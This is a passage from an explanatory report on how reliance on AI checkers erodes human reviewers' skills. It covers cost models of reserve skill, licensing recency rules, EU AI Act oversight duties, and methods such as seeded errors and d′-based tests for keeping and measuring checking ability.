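With the best checker, the organisation gives up routine practice and keeps only a little training, because the first units of training are cheaper. Its staff are excellent at finding errors with the software's help, but when the software fails they do little better than untrained people, who find about 13% of errors. The danger is greatest at the start of a failure, because the organisation starts rebuilding their skill at once and after ten periods has nearly caught up with the others.

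The table does not show that the organisation made a mistake. Over a long history that includes good periods and failures, the organisation misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest checker. It misses more during failures (41.3% against 23.0%), but it misses so many fewer the rest of the time that its clients are safer on average.

The value of human skill depends on how long failures of the automated checker last, as well as how often they happen. Two services might both be unavailable a fifth of the time, one on scattered days and the other for months at a time. Retraining during a short failure does little good because the software is back before the training takes effect, but during a long failure it can prevent many later errors. In Gan and Gan's example, longer failures nearly double the value of a first unit of skill while the checker is down, and reduce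 it while the checker works. A firm therefore can't decide how much skill to keep just from a supplier's promise of 80% availability.

### How much skill to hold in reserve

A firm can rely on retraining its lawyers after a software failure only if their existing skill lasts until the training takes effect.

In an example from Gan and Gan, staff need a skill level of 1 to find enough errors, lose 10% of their skill each period, and get no benefit from new training for four periods. If a period is a month and the software fails at the start of January, training that begins immediately won't help until May, so the skill the lawyers already have must last through April.

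| Skill at the start of January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.729 |
| 1.372 | 1.235 | 1.111 | 1.000 |

Lawyers who start with exactly enough skill fall short in February, and the shortfall grows by April. To have enough in April, they must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.372, times the required skill. Skill here is measured in d′², so 37% more skill doesn't mean finding 37% more errors.

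The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If the lawyers lost 20% of their skill each month instead of 10%, they would need to start with about 1.95. If they lost 10% but training took seven months to help, they would need about 1.88. They would need less if colleagues were already partway through training, or if the firm could bring in lawyers from elsewhere. They would also need less if they regained skill by checking contracts without the software, as the accountants did when they slowly relearned their work.

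### The lowest expected cost and a guaranteed minimum

The organisation with the best checker minimised its *expected* cost, which weights each possible loss by its probability. If failures are rare, the errors people would miss during one hardly affect the total, even if there are many. But if the organisation guarantees that it will find at least half of the errors whenever the software is down, it must be able to do so even if the software fails only once in ten years.

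This gives a guaranteed minimum one practical advantage, because a firm can set it without estimating how often the software will fail and for how long. The firm needs those estimates to minimise expected cost, but a few years of records may not include a single serious failure.

Gan and Gan calculated what a 50% minimum would add to each organisation's costs. Only the organisation with the best checker would have to pay more, because the others would keep enough skill anyway.

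| Checker | Cost per period with no minimum | Extra cost of the minimum | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 1.835 | 0 | 1.835 |
| Intermediate | 1.203 | 0 | 1.203 |
| Best | 0.701 | 0.106 | 0.807 |

*In the model's own units, with all three organisations starting from the same level of skill*

The minimum raises the best-equipped organisation's costs by about 15%, but they are still less than half those of the organisation with the weakest checker. On these figures, a firm that wants to keep its lawyers in practice should still buy better software and spend some of the savings on practice.

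An organisation may keep less skill if someone else bears the losses. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that pays for all the harm keeps enough skill to find 50% of errors when the checker first fails, while one that pays for only 30% of the harm keeps enough to find 23%. If the oven maker would bear most of the cost of a bad contract, the law firm has less reason to keep its lawyers in practice than the oven maker would like. Making the firm liable for the harm could correct this, but even a firm that pays for all the harm has no reason to meet a minimum that costs more than it saves.

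### Accepting more false alarms

During a failure, the firm could also tell its lawyers to object more readily. This shifts their criterion and doesn't require any extra skill.

In the example with the best checker, staff who wrongly flag 5% of sound work find 21.5% of errors when the checker first fails. If they wrongly flag 20%, they find 50.6%. Suppose the firm reviews 1,000 contracts while the software is down, and 50 of them contain a serious error. At the 5% rate, its lawyers would catch about 11 bad contracts and wrongly hold back about 48 sound ones. At the 20% rate, they would catch about 25 and wrongly hold back 190.

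A firm that wants to find 90% of errors would need 8.31 units of skill at the stricter setting and 4.26 at the looser one, so accepting more false alarms can replace about half of the skill. But someone then has to separate the good flagged contracts from the bad. If nobody at the firm can do that, all the flagged contracts and the clients involved have to wait until the software returns. If the firm suspends the service, it lets no errors through, but it holds back every contract, even the unflagged ones.

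### How far to trust the model

Gan and Gan chose their numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from real organisations. The fall from 99.3% to 21.5% was simulated, and no hospital, airline or law firm has recorded a similar fall. The drop in the Polish colonoscopy study was far smaller, and lost skill may not have caused it.

The assumed rates of loss are also hypothetical. If a period is a month, a 10% loss happens to match how fast accuracy faded in the large review of procedural skills. But those skills had a physical component, and the review did not measure accuracy as d′².

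The main simulation assumes that skill fades by 15% per period, so half of it is gone after a little over four periods. The simulated software's failures last about eight periods on average. For a lawyer who would lose half her skill in six months, that means failures of about a year. Software that stops working usually comes back within hours or days. The example fits the simulation better if the software keeps running but can no longer handle some of the work, for instance because the courts have changed how they read indemnities and the supplier takes a year to catch up.

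The model may also be wrong to assume that people and software supply separate evidence that adds up, so that either can partly replace the other. Some tools make expertise more valuable. For example, a program might highlight forty clauses that could limit an indemnity. A reviewer who doesn't understand indemnities can do little with the list, while an experienced lawyer may find the one that matters in a few minutes. Improving that program would give the firm more reason to keep her skilled.

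Even within the model, better software doesn't always reduce the value of skill. If reviewers may object to only 1% of sound work, they need a lot of evidence before objecting. A reviewer and a weak software checker may have enough evidence only when combined, so improving one makes the other more useful. Gan and Gan show that this happens only while people and software together find fewer than half of the errors, so it wouldn't justify the lawyer's drafting practice if a program found nearly all of them.

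The simulation probably also overstates how well people and software work together. Reviewers in the model make full use of the checker's evidence without letting it weaken their own judgement, but real reviewers are prone to automation bias. This hardly affects the total share of errors found with the best checker, because the software and an untrained person would find 99.1% between them. It matters more with a mediocre checker, because the organisation depends on its staff to find what the software misses.

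Some of the model's simplifications may make skill look less valuable than it is. The model leaves out the possibility that practised staff might repair or replace a broken checker sooner. It also assumes that errors are equally common whether or not the checker works. If a change to the firm's systems both disables the checker and introduces new mistakes, the lawyers will face more errors without its help, and a firm that planned for the average error rate will have kept too little skill.

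### When nobody knows that the checker has failed

The model applies to failures that the organisation knows about, but the firm wouldn't know about a failure in the oven contract. The software is running and the draft looks finished, so the lawyer has no reason to take extra care, and the firm has no reason to delay the contract or accept more false alarms.

If the software misses only a few errors in every 1,000, the firm may reasonably accept that, as it once accepted the lawyer's own mistakes. It is more serious if the software has stopped detecting a whole class of error without warning, perhaps because its supplier has replaced the underlying model. The reviewers would then believe that the software was still catching those errors, so they might do even worse than the staff in the simulation, who knew that their checker was down.

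Gan and Gan suggest regularly testing the checker on new cases with known answers, which would reveal this kind of silent failure. Someone has to write those cases and decide which errors to include. A person who has never thought about recalls won't test whether the software catches a missing recall clause, so the software will pass even if it can't. The firm may need only two or three lawyers who can write good tests instead of thirty who can draft, but it can't choose them from people who have only ever approved automated work.

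## What licences and oversight laws ask of the person who signs

The oven maker might expect the lawyer's regulator to notice if she can no longer check a contract. Regulators decide who may practise, and many renew a licence only if its holder has met some requirement for keeping up, but these requirements differ widely. Some count hours of education or time spent in a job, which someone in an approval role can easily accumulate. Others set a practice minimum, which requires people to have done the work itself a set number of times, or for a set time, within a recent period. A few also test whether people can still do the work.

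| Rule | What it counts | Could someone who only approves work satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing education for Australian health professions | Hours of learning, most often 20 a year | Yes |
| Recent practice for Australian doctors | Hours in any job that uses medical knowledge | Probably |
| Recent practice for Australian osteopaths who treat patients | Hours of clinical practice | Probably not |
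| Recent experience for US airline pilots | Take-offs and landings | No |
| Active status for US reactor operators | Shifts worked, plus an annual operating test | No |
| Human oversight under the EU's AI Act | Nothing specific, though overseers must have the "necessary competence" | The law doesn't say |

### Renewing a medical licence from a desk

Ahpra, a national agency, registers Australia's health practitioners together with a board for each profession. Ahpra's *Review of registration standards* (2026) defines practice as any role, paid or unpaid, in which people use their professional skills and knowledge. This includes treating patients, management, administration, research, advisory work and policy.

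The Medical Board of Australia requires doctors to complete 152 hours of practice (four full-time weeks) in a year or 456 hours (twelve weeks) over three years, according to its *FAQ*. Four weeks a year in a medical policy job is enough, but a doctor whose only practice is writing an occasional prescription won't reach the required hours. The rule doesn't mention AI, but a doctor who reads and approves AI-written reports is using medical knowledge, so four weeks of approvals a year would probably be enough.

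If the board audits a doctor, it accepts evidence such as a letter from an employer, an appointment diary or billing records. These show that the doctor worked, but not whether she could have done the work without the software. She can also do all twelve weeks in one block and then take more than two and a half years off. Many unused skills fade in that time, though experience may slow the loss.

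A surgeon who moves to a non-surgical job can keep his specialist registration if he still uses his surgical knowledge, works the minimum hours and completes his continuing education. But the Medical Board of Australia doesn't assume that he can still operate. If he wants to return to surgery, the board treats this as a change in his scope of practice and may require training or a return-to-practice plan, depending on how long he has been away.

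This protects patients reasonably well from the surgeon, because his move from an office to an operating theatre is easy to see. But a radiologist whose hospital buys software to draft her reports may stop doing most of her old work without changing her post, title or department. Neither she nor the hospital is likely to consider this a change of scope. If the software fails and she has to read scans alone, nobody will ask her for a return-to-practice plan, because her record shows no break from practice.

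Six boards, including the doctors' board, require practitioners who substantially change their scope of practice to submit a plan for becoming competent in the new work. Ahpra proposes to drop this requirement for the professions in its review, which don't include medicine. It would rely instead on employers, on its power to investigate, and on practitioners recognising the limits of their own skill. Professionals who only approve automated work may be bad at recognising those limits, because the work they approve is still good.

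Regulators can set stricter rules. Osteopaths who treat patients must have done 450 hours of clinical practice in the past three years, and chiropractors have a similar requirement. Requirements in other professions are very low. Psychologists need 250 hours over five years, or about an hour a week, and dentists need only have practised at some point in the past five years.

### Hours of education

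The boards also require continuing education, and again they mostly count hours. Eight of the boards in Ahpra's review require 20 hours a year, while doctors, whose board is not taking part, need 50. Ahpra's researchers found very limited evidence for any particular number of hours, but they did find that interactive education works best. The draft standard would therefore require five of the 20 hours to involve exchanges with other practitioners.

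A similar rule would help the lawyer somewhat. She could learn from a lecture on recent judgments that courts now read a certain clause differently, and then catch a draft that relied on the old reading. The lecture would give her much less practice at working out that a definition on page 3 limits an indemnity. Five hours of discussing real contracts with colleagues might help with that, but she could also spend those hours on something easier, and her record would look the same.

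### Landings that pilots must make themselves

To fly passengers, an airline pilot must have made three take-offs and three landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days, according to *Pilot qualification* in the eCFR, the US government's online copy of its regulations. Approving other people's flight plans doesn't count towards this requirement.

Pilots can make these landings in an approved simulator. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* says this has always been a "routine chore" for relief pilots on long international flights, who get few chances to land. Many domestic pilots also had to use simulators for this during the pandemic.

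A pilot who misses the deadline must make three take-offs and landings under the supervision of a check pilot, including a take-off with a simulated failure of the most critical engine and an instrument approach to the lowest limits the airline may use. The check pilot can require further manoeuvres before certifying that the pilot is proficient. A pilot who has been away therefore gets a harder test than one who met the deadline with three easy landings in good weather.

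The airline rule doesn't specify how much of each flight the pilot must fly by hand. A rule for smaller commercial operators, in eCFR's *Pilot qualifications*, requires the captain of a passenger flight to have made the landings as the "sole manipulator of the flight controls". The airline rule doesn't include that phrase or require any practice at navigating without the computer, which is where the Boeing 747 pilots in NASA's simulator did worst.

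The FAA knew that counting landings was not enough. In 2013, citing an increase in handling errors, it encouraged airlines to include more hand flying in their normal flights and training. According to Gan and Gan, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General audited the results three years later and found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots trained to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient at flying by hand. The FAA also could not easily find out how often pilots flew by hand.

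The audit suggests that a regulator may learn little about a particular skill from a practice minimum. The FAA could establish that every airline pilot had landed three times in recent months, but not whether pilots were flying by hand less often. The audit is ten years old, however, and it doesn't show that pilots had stopped practising.

### The reactor operator's annual test

The rules for American reactor operators are the strictest of these. Under eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*, an operator has to work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep a licence active. That comes to at least 224 hours a year, not much more than an Australian doctor needs, but the operator has to spend them performing an operator's functions and spread them across all four quarters. The licence also covers only one facility.

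An operator who falls short of the minimum must work 40 hours under the direction of a qualified colleague before returning, including a complete tour of the plant and the procedures for handing over a shift. Operators of reactors that don't produce power, such as research reactors, need only four hours a quarter.

Working shifts would not keep an operator in practice, because on an ordinary day the reactor runs steadily and the operator mostly watches, which is the situation Bainbridge worried about. The regulations therefore list tasks that operators must practise, some every year and others every two years. These tasks include shutting the plant down, dealing with a loss of coolant, and responding when an automatic control system malfunctions. Operators can use a simulator for tasks they can't practise at the plant. A plant may also get approval to use its own training programme instead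 of following the list.

Senior operators, who direct the others, get credit for this practice if they direct someone else at the controls. That rule alone would let a supervisor go years without touching the controls. But senior operators must also pass the annual operating test, where they must show they can perform the necessary actions. A written examination tests their knowledge. If they fail, the regulator may require more training before they return to licensed duties.

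The test makes the practice rules less important, because it can reveal a loss of skill in someone who has met every minimum. The law firm has no such test, so its lawyer could approve contracts for ten years without ever having to find an error in one while her supervisor watched.

Even this system has weaknesses. The regulator can run the tests, but the plant usually gives them and certifies the results, so an employer short of operators has a reason to want them to pass. A pass can also hide a decline, since some of the pilots in Ebbatson's research had just passed their licence checks but flew by hand less well than the airline wanted. A reactor operator's test mainly measures how well someone runs the plant, whereas a test for the lawyer would have to include contracts that someone else had drafted badly, since she might write a good indemnity and still overlook a bad one.

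### What the law requires of people who oversee AI

The European Union's AI Act regulates the people who check machines more directly. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include certain listed uses and some AI built into regulated products. Organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the law's text in the European Commission's *Article 26*. Parliament and the member states amended the Act in July 2026 but left this sentence unchanged, as the amended text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

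The Act doesn't define the necessary competence or set out how an organisation should measure it. Gan and Gan point out that it also doesn't specify how to maintain competence once AI performs the routine work. The Act sets no minimum amount of practice and requires no retesting. Article 26 lets organisations decide how to use their own resources to carry out the oversight measures that the system's provider recommends.

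The wording arguably already covers loss of skill. It requires overseers to have the competence, so an organisation that keeps someone in the role after she has lost it may be breaking the law. But someone would have to discover the loss first. Reactor operators discover it when they fail a test, but there is no such test for overseers.

The records the Act requires may not help much either. Organisations must keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs for at least six months. If they delete the logs after that, an inspector can't compare how often a reviewer corrected the system this year with how often she did five years ago.

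Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. It also says overseers should be aware of automation bias, meaning that they may trust the system too much. This awareness helps a reviewer who has the skill to check a draft but isn't using it, though not one who is suspicious of the draft but no longer knows what to look for. The World Economic Forum article on the oversight paradox argues more broadly that the Act wrongly assumes a stable relationship between human and machine abilities.

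These duties do not apply yet. The July amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Nobody yet knows how strictly courts and regulators will interpret "necessary competence".

The same amendments weakened a duty that was already in force. Article 4 used to require organisations to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff who work with AI. Now they must take measures to "support the development" of that literacy, as Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) explains. An organisation can comply with the new wording by offering suitable training, even if some of its staff learn little. Even the old wording would not have done much for the oven maker, because the lawyer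 could know a great deal about how language models go wrong without remembering that a cap can limit an indemnity.

### Human review that has to be meaningful

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, comes closer to requiring skill when the decision is made. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that significantly affect a person if they are based solely on automated processing. An organisation can't avoid the restriction by adding a token reviewer. According to the World Economic Forum, regulators say that human involvement must be meaningful and that the reviewer needs the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh all the relevant data.

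Under this guidance, a reviewer needs both the power to stop a decision and the ability to judge it, two requirements that many policies treat as one. They also seem to apply at each decision rather than when the reviewer is appointed. Suppose a bank employee reviews loan applications that an AI system has rejected. If she understood credit risk when she took the job but has since forgotten how to weigh an applicant's records, her review may no longer be meaningful, and the bank may be making automated decisions without admitting it.

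A rejected applicant would have trouble proving that the reviewer lacked the necessary knowledge. The bank's records would show that she was qualified, that she had the authority to overrule the system, and when she made her decision. The applicant would need something like a test of her knowledge, and the guidance doesn't call for the bank to hold one.

Neither law is likely to help the oven maker. Article 22 protects individuals, not companies, and drafting a supply contract is probably not a high-risk use under the AI Act. It would be hard to set minimum amounts of practice in laws this general, because knowing how many landings a pilot needs doesn't help determine how many loan files a bank employee should assess unaided. The AI Act leaves other legal duties in place, so a regulator that knows a profession well could add its own minimum, though the Australian rules suggest it might count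 approvals as practice.

### Why regulators hesitate to demand more practice

Regulators have good reason to be careful about setting a minimum amount of practice. Ahpra admits there is no good evidence for how much practice people need to remain competent. Its research found that this seems to depend on how long they have been away, how experienced they were before, and how complex the task is. Any single minimum will therefore be too strict for some practitioners and too lenient for others.

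The hours of practice required vary widely. Doctors in British Columbia need 960 hours over three years, more than twice the Australian minimum, according to the limbic's *Board proposes new test for doctors returning to practice*. The Medical Board of Australia accepts that its minimum is lower than those of comparable regulators, but says that annual renewal and continuing education also protect the public. In *Have your say on the review of the Recency of practice registration* (2025), the board proposed lowering the minimum slightly, to 150 or 450 hours, to match other professions, and said it wanted to balance public safety with workforce flexibility.

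A stricter rule can also remove people who are safe to practise. Nurses in Australia currently need 450 hours of practice over five years. Ahpra proposes to require those hours within the past three years, or 150 hours within the past year, because it is concerned that skills fade and that the public wouldn't regard practice from five years ago as recent. A nurse who worked full time until four years ago, then stopped to raise a child, would meet the current rule but fail the proposed one.

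The Australian Nursing and Midwifery Federation (2026), the country's largest nursing union, opposes the change in its submission, *Draft Revised Recency of Practice and Continuing Professional Development Registration Standards*. It says that Ahpra has neither shown that the change would make patients safer nor estimated how many nurses would lose their registration. It expects the burden to fall mainly on women, part-time staff and rural nurses. Nurses who don't meet the standard may also struggle to return to practice, because most states have few approved re-entry programmes and employers are reluctant to hire people with conditions on their registration.

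The union would be expected to oppose a stricter rule, since it represents the people who would have to meet it. Its point about evidence is fair, though, because Ahpra's own review also found the evidence poor. The AMA, the doctors' association, also asked for as little regulatory burden as possible because of staff shortages. But the college of general practitioners, RACGP (2026), supported the proposed hours as a reasonable balance between safety and flexibility.

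For approval roles, what people do in their required hours matters more than how many hours they must work, though most of this argument is about the number. A regulator could keep the total the same and require some of those hours to be unaided work. That would cause problems for doctors who now run hospitals or write health policy, because they would have to treat patients again or give up their registration, and some of those jobs benefit from a registered doctor.

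When fewer people are allowed to review, each of them has more to check. Suppose ten lawyers review 300 contracts a week, and two of them fail to meet a new minimum practice requirement. The other eight go from 30 contracts each to 37 or 38. The firm has removed its least practised reviewers, but the rest are more likely to hurry, so it may catch fewer errors than before.

Practice minimums have also added little cost in the past, because they count work that somebody had to do anyway. A reactor operator completes the required seven shifts a quarter by working a normal schedule. Ahpra presents it as an advantage that practitioners can meet its rules through their day-to-day jobs. When those jobs consist of approvals, this is no longer an advantage, and the regulator has to either count the approvals as practice or make employers pay for work that the software would have done.

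If a firm of 30 lawyers had each of them spend seven days a quarter drafting without the software, as reactor operators spend seven shifts at the plant, it would give up 840 working days a year, or nearly four lawyers' time. That could be expensive, even though the firm would get some usable contracts in return. It would probably want to know whether fewer days, or a different kind of practice, would keep its lawyers just as good at finding errors.

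## Ways to keep and test the skill to verify

If each lawyer in a firm of 30 spent seven days a quarter drafting, it would take up nearly four lawyers' time, so the firm will look for a method that takes less time. Several exist, and researchers have tested some of them, but only on students, trainees or people who still did the work themselves. So nobody knows how well any method protects the checking skill of someone who has only approved work for years.

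| Method | What it should keep in practice | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Doing some work without the software | Producing the work and seeing what each part does | Pilots with more recent practice fly more accurately |
| Rotating between doing and approving | The same, plus knowledge of current practice | Some employers do it, but without measured results |
| Recording a judgement before seeing the machine's | Independent thinking about each case | One experiment with 30 maritime students comes close |
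| Simulation with feedback | Handling problems that rarely occur | Tested for learning clinical skills |
| Refresher training | Remembering what to do | Three randomised experiments with students |
| Seeded errors | Attention to rare mistakes | Tested as a measure, but not as a way to keep skill |

### Going back to the work

The lawyer could draft a contract by hand now and then, which uses more of her skill than any other method. But if one draft takes as long as ten reviews and she normally reviews 300 contracts a year, a draft every quarter takes 13% of her working year, and a draft every month takes 40%.

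Small amounts of practice may not be enough to keep the skill. The Polish doctors each performed about 34 unaided colonoscopies in the three months after the software arrived, and they still found fewer adenomas than before. If the software caused that fall, drafting four contracts a year would probably do little to protect the skills of a lawyer who uses automated drafting for everything else.

She could instead review some contracts with the software's highlights switched off, then switch them on before each one goes out. This is much cheaper and gives her practice at finding errors, though not at drafting. Gan and Gan propose a rule for this, modelled on the one for reactor operators, but nobody has tried it. Reviewers would check a minimum amount of work unaided, take a regular test, and work under supervision if they fell below the minimum. The employer would base the minimum on how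 many errors it needs people to find, rather than on hours.

Rotation gives people longer spells of practice. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI. A lawyer who drafted for three months would also see what the other side objected to, which she rarely learns from approving drafts. The US Navy's reactor programme moves headquarters staff into field posts for similar reasons, but its safety record can't show how much rotation contributed to its success.

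Long spells of drafting might work better than odd days. The Norwegian researchers suspect that any loss of skill from using colonoscopy software fades once doctors stop using it, which would favour three months of drafting over one day a week. But the loss could return when the lawyer goes back to the software. Rotation also leaves fewer lawyers to review contracts. If a quarter of them are drafting at any time, the others each have a third more contracts to check.

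### Writing down a judgement first

Mitchell and colleagues propose "pre-commitment", in which the reviewer records her own view before she sees the machine's output. For the oven contract, the lawyer would read the client's emails and list the payments that the cap should exclude before opening the draft. She may still forget recalls, but not because the draft influenced her.

The maritime students who had to enter values before the software diagnosed a fault worked more methodically after the software was removed. This result is encouraging, but the experiment was short, and the students were gathering data rather than committing to an answer. The effect on a professional's skill over several years remains untested.

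If each list takes 15 minutes, 300 contracts a year would take the lawyer 75 hours, or a little over nine working days. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI. A busy reviewer could paste in last week's list, so the firm would have to look at what she writes. But if the firm keeps the lists, it will have a dated record of what she thought without the software, which it can compare with errors found later.

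### Simulated audits and operations

A simulation can show the lawyer five missing recall clauses in one afternoon, whereas she might see only one in a decade of ordinary work. She also learns what she missed. Medical teachers often combine simulation with "deliberate practice", which *Simulation-Based Mastery Learning with Deliberate Practice Improves Clinical Performance in Spinal Anesthesia* describes as focused repetition by motivated learners, with clear goals, precise measurement and immediate feedback.

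A 2011 review by McGaghie and others found that this combination was better than traditional clinical teaching for acquiring specific clinical skills, according to a summary in *Simulations as a mode of clinical training in healthcare professions*. The younger colleague needs to acquire a skill, but the summary doesn't cover how to keep one, which is what the lawyer has to do.

Some of the benefit may also come from more teaching. In the spinal anaesthesia trial, one group had the standard course plus deliberate practice, while the other had only the standard course. In a comment on the trial, Walsh (2014) wrote that it was perhaps unsurprising that people who received more good teaching did better. This matters to a law firm considering an expensive simulator, because the same hours with a good teacher might work as well.

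Deloitte is building simulations for beginners in audit. ICAEW's *How Deloitte is reshaping its audit training for the AI age* (2026), an interview by the accountants' professional body with Deloitte's UK head of audit, describes a new programme for graduates in England and Wales, due to start in September 2026. Trainees will do a cash reconciliation themselves (matching a company's cash records with the bank's), review one produced by an AI tool, and carry out a mock audit in groups.

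This is a sensible design because trainees learn the task before they check a machine's version of it. Each will get 135 days of study leave over three years, 22 more than before, but that includes leave for exams, so it doesn't measure the time spent on simulations. Deloitte has no results yet and says it will adapt the programme after watching the first group. Deloitte's *Early Careers Opportunities in Audit & Assurance* presents the programme to applicants largely as a way to avoid juggling exams and work.

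KPMG, another large accounting firm, brought nearly 1,000 audit interns to its Florida training centre in the summer of 2026 for several days of exercises in critical thinking and judgement. In one two-hour exercise, they read financial statements, newspaper articles and an organisation chart to decide whether someone at a bakery had embezzled money. Globes' *We Visited the Camp Where KPMG Teaches Accountants to Think Critically* reports that KPMG expects people to stop doing routine tests of payroll and revenue contracts within two to three years. Auditors used to gain some of their experience from those tests, and it is too early to know whether a few days of exercises can replace them.

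### Half-hour refreshers

Refresher training has the best experimental evidence. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, taught 240 engineering students to start up a simulated waste-water plant. They ran three experiments, each with a different version of the procedure. A week after the training, most of the students had a refresher of about half an hour. Some started the plant four times with the manual, some started it once as a test, and others did exercises on a computer without running the plant. In the third week, everyone had to start the plant without help.

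| Refresher | Fixed order of steps | Steps that depend on conditions | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four practice runs | 26% | 35% | 35% |
| One test run | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Computer exercises | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |

*Average share of possible mistakes that students made in the third week*

The groups' averages had been between 11% and 27% after the original training, so students without a refresher forgot a great deal in two weeks. Students who practised made the fewest mistakes in all three experiments, but they did clearly better than tested students only in the second. In that experiment, the refreshers as a group were not clearly better than no refresher. The students who practised also had four attempts and the tested students had one, so the amount of practice may explain the difference.

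The computer exercises were the closest to reviewing, because they included finding errors in a written version of the procedure. They seem to have helped less than practice did, which fits the view that checking alone is a poor way to maintain the skill of doing the work. But Frank and Kluge tested only how well students ran the plant, so the students who had practised finding errors might still have been the best at finding them.

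Half an hour is not long, but the lawyer has much more to remember than a procedure of about a dozen steps. Her refreshers would have to cover many kinds of clause, and she would probably need them periodically for the rest of her career. The review *Procedural skill retention and decay* gives estimates to help decide when refreshers are due, though they come from skills with a physical component. She has an advantage over the students, because experienced and motivated people are more likely to keep a complex skill for a long time, according to Ruhr University Bochum (2022), where Frank and Kluge carried out their experiments.

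### Planting errors in ordinary work

Airports insert false images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and record whether the screeners notice. Mistakes planted to test reviewers in this way are called seeded errors. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting them in the output of AI agents and treating a miss as a sign that the reviewer needs a break, a different task or retraining.

The breast cancer researchers similarly mixed known cases into a hospital's routine work, so seeded cases can measure how well people check under ordinary conditions. They may also improve checking, since short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback helped in the laboratory searches, although false alarms also increased. But a planted error mainly makes the lawyer pay attention and can't teach her to draft.

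Judging one person takes a lot of planted errors. If the firm puts an error in one contract in 20, a lawyer who reviews 300 contracts a year will see 15 errors. If she finds nine, her true detection rate could be anywhere from about a third to five-sixths, which is little use for deciding whether she needs retraining. Thirty such lawyers would see 450 planted errors in a year, so the firm could estimate its overall rate much more precisely. The firm also has to remove every planted error before the contract reaches the client.

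### Numbers that look like oversight

Many employers already count how often reviewers overrule the machine, but that count doesn't show how many errors the reviewers miss. Suppose lawyers at two firms each correct 2 contracts in 100. At one firm the software made serious errors in only those two, while at the other it made them in ten, so eight bad contracts went to clients. The firms' records would look identical, and only an independent check or planted errors would distinguish them.

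Mitchell and colleagues suggest more revealing records, such as whether reviewers spend less time on each case while approving just as many, whether they disagree less as the work gets harder, and whether they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These are proposals, and they measure attention better than skill. A lawyer who has forgotten how definitions work can still spend twenty minutes on page 3. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such records are a form of workplace surveillance that managers could use to rate staff. A lawyer who knows that her firm counts minutes may leave each contract open without reading it.

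Training records are easier to collect but less informative. In one KPMG exercise, interns had to design a logo without using blue, and only senior interns could use the scissors. The exercise may have taught them to cope with awkward constraints, but an attendance record would not distinguish it from an hour spent looking for fraud.

Counting reviewers can mislead too. Gan and Gan give the example of ICLR, a large AI conference, where submissions rose by about 60% between 2024 and 2025 and the list of reviewers more than doubled. The number of area chairs, who weigh the reviewers' reports and help decide, grew by only 32%, so each handled about 14 papers instead of 12, even though the conference had more reviewers per paper.

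To learn which errors a lawyer would find unaided, the firm has to turn the software off. It is tempting to count the errors that get past the lawyer and the software together, since clients care about that number, but it doesn't measure what she can find on her own.

### A test with 200 contracts

Suppose the firm gives the lawyer 200 contracts she hasn't seen. Half contain a serious error, other experts have confirmed that the rest are sound, and the software is off. She finds 50 of the 100 errors and wrongly flags 5 of the sound contracts. Her d′, the measure of how well she can tell faulty contracts from sound ones, is

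d′ = z(0.50) − z(0.05) = 0 + 1.645 = 1.645

Gan and Gan put the standard error at about 0.25, so her true d′ probably lies between about 1.2 and 2.1. At the same false-alarm rate, she would find between 31 and 69 of every 100 errors, so even a test this long measures one person's skill only roughly.

It is still good enough to answer some questions. To find 90% of the errors with 5% false alarms, she would need

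d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.05) ≈ 2.926

That is about five standard errors above her result. If the firm has told clients that its lawyers can catch nine errors in ten without the software, the test clearly shows that this lawyer can't.

The test is much worse at showing decline. In Gan and Gan's main example, people who get no practice lose 15% of their trained skill each period.

| | Errors found in 100 | d′ |
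|---|---|---|
| The 90% standard | 90 | 2.93 |
| Lawyer's first test | 50 | 1.65 |
| One period later | 45 | 1.53 |
| Eight periods later | 25 | 0.96 |

*Expected results with 5% false alarms and no practice after the first test*

After one period, her d′ has fallen by 0.12. Each test has a standard error of 0.25, so the difference between two tests has a standard error of about 0.35, three times the decline the firm is trying to detect. She could easily score higher on the second test even though she has got worse. The firm would need roughly 7,000 faulty and 7,000 sound contracts in each test to have an 80% chance of detecting the decline. Even after eight periods, when she finds half as many errors as before, repeating the 200-contract test has only about an even chance of showing a clear decline.

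Adding sound contracts to the test helps because the lawyer flags so few of them that her false-alarm rate is the least certain part of the result. Using 400 sound contracts instead of 100 reduces the standard error to 0.16, which is still larger than the skill lost in one period. The firm will usually do better to wait longer between tests or combine the results of many lawyers. It can then see whether its lawyers as a group are losing skill, but it won't know early which ones are.

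The firm can also repeat the test with the software on, using new contracts. In Gan and Gan's example, the lawyer's d′ rises to 2.993. Its square is 8.96, compared with 2.71 without the software, so the software adds 6.25. The firm then tests the software alone. If the software's squared d′ is also 6.25, the lawyer is using all the evidence it provides. If the software scores 10 alone but adds only 6.25, either it mostly detects what she would have noticed anyway, or she isn't using its evidence well, perhaps because she defers to it too readily.

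At half an hour per contract, the first test takes 100 hours, or more than 12 working days. Someone also has to prepare the contracts. Because half of the test contracts are faulty, the firm still needs to plant errors in her normal workload to learn what she catches in routine work.

### Objections to testing and practice

Planted errors may not resemble real ones. Someone who plants many errors will tend to choose ones that are easy to make and easy to grade, such as a deleted exception, and lawyers may learn to look for those. The firm can make the test more realistic by using errors from old disputes and insurance claims. But as Gan and Gan accept, a test measures only the kinds of error its designers thought of.

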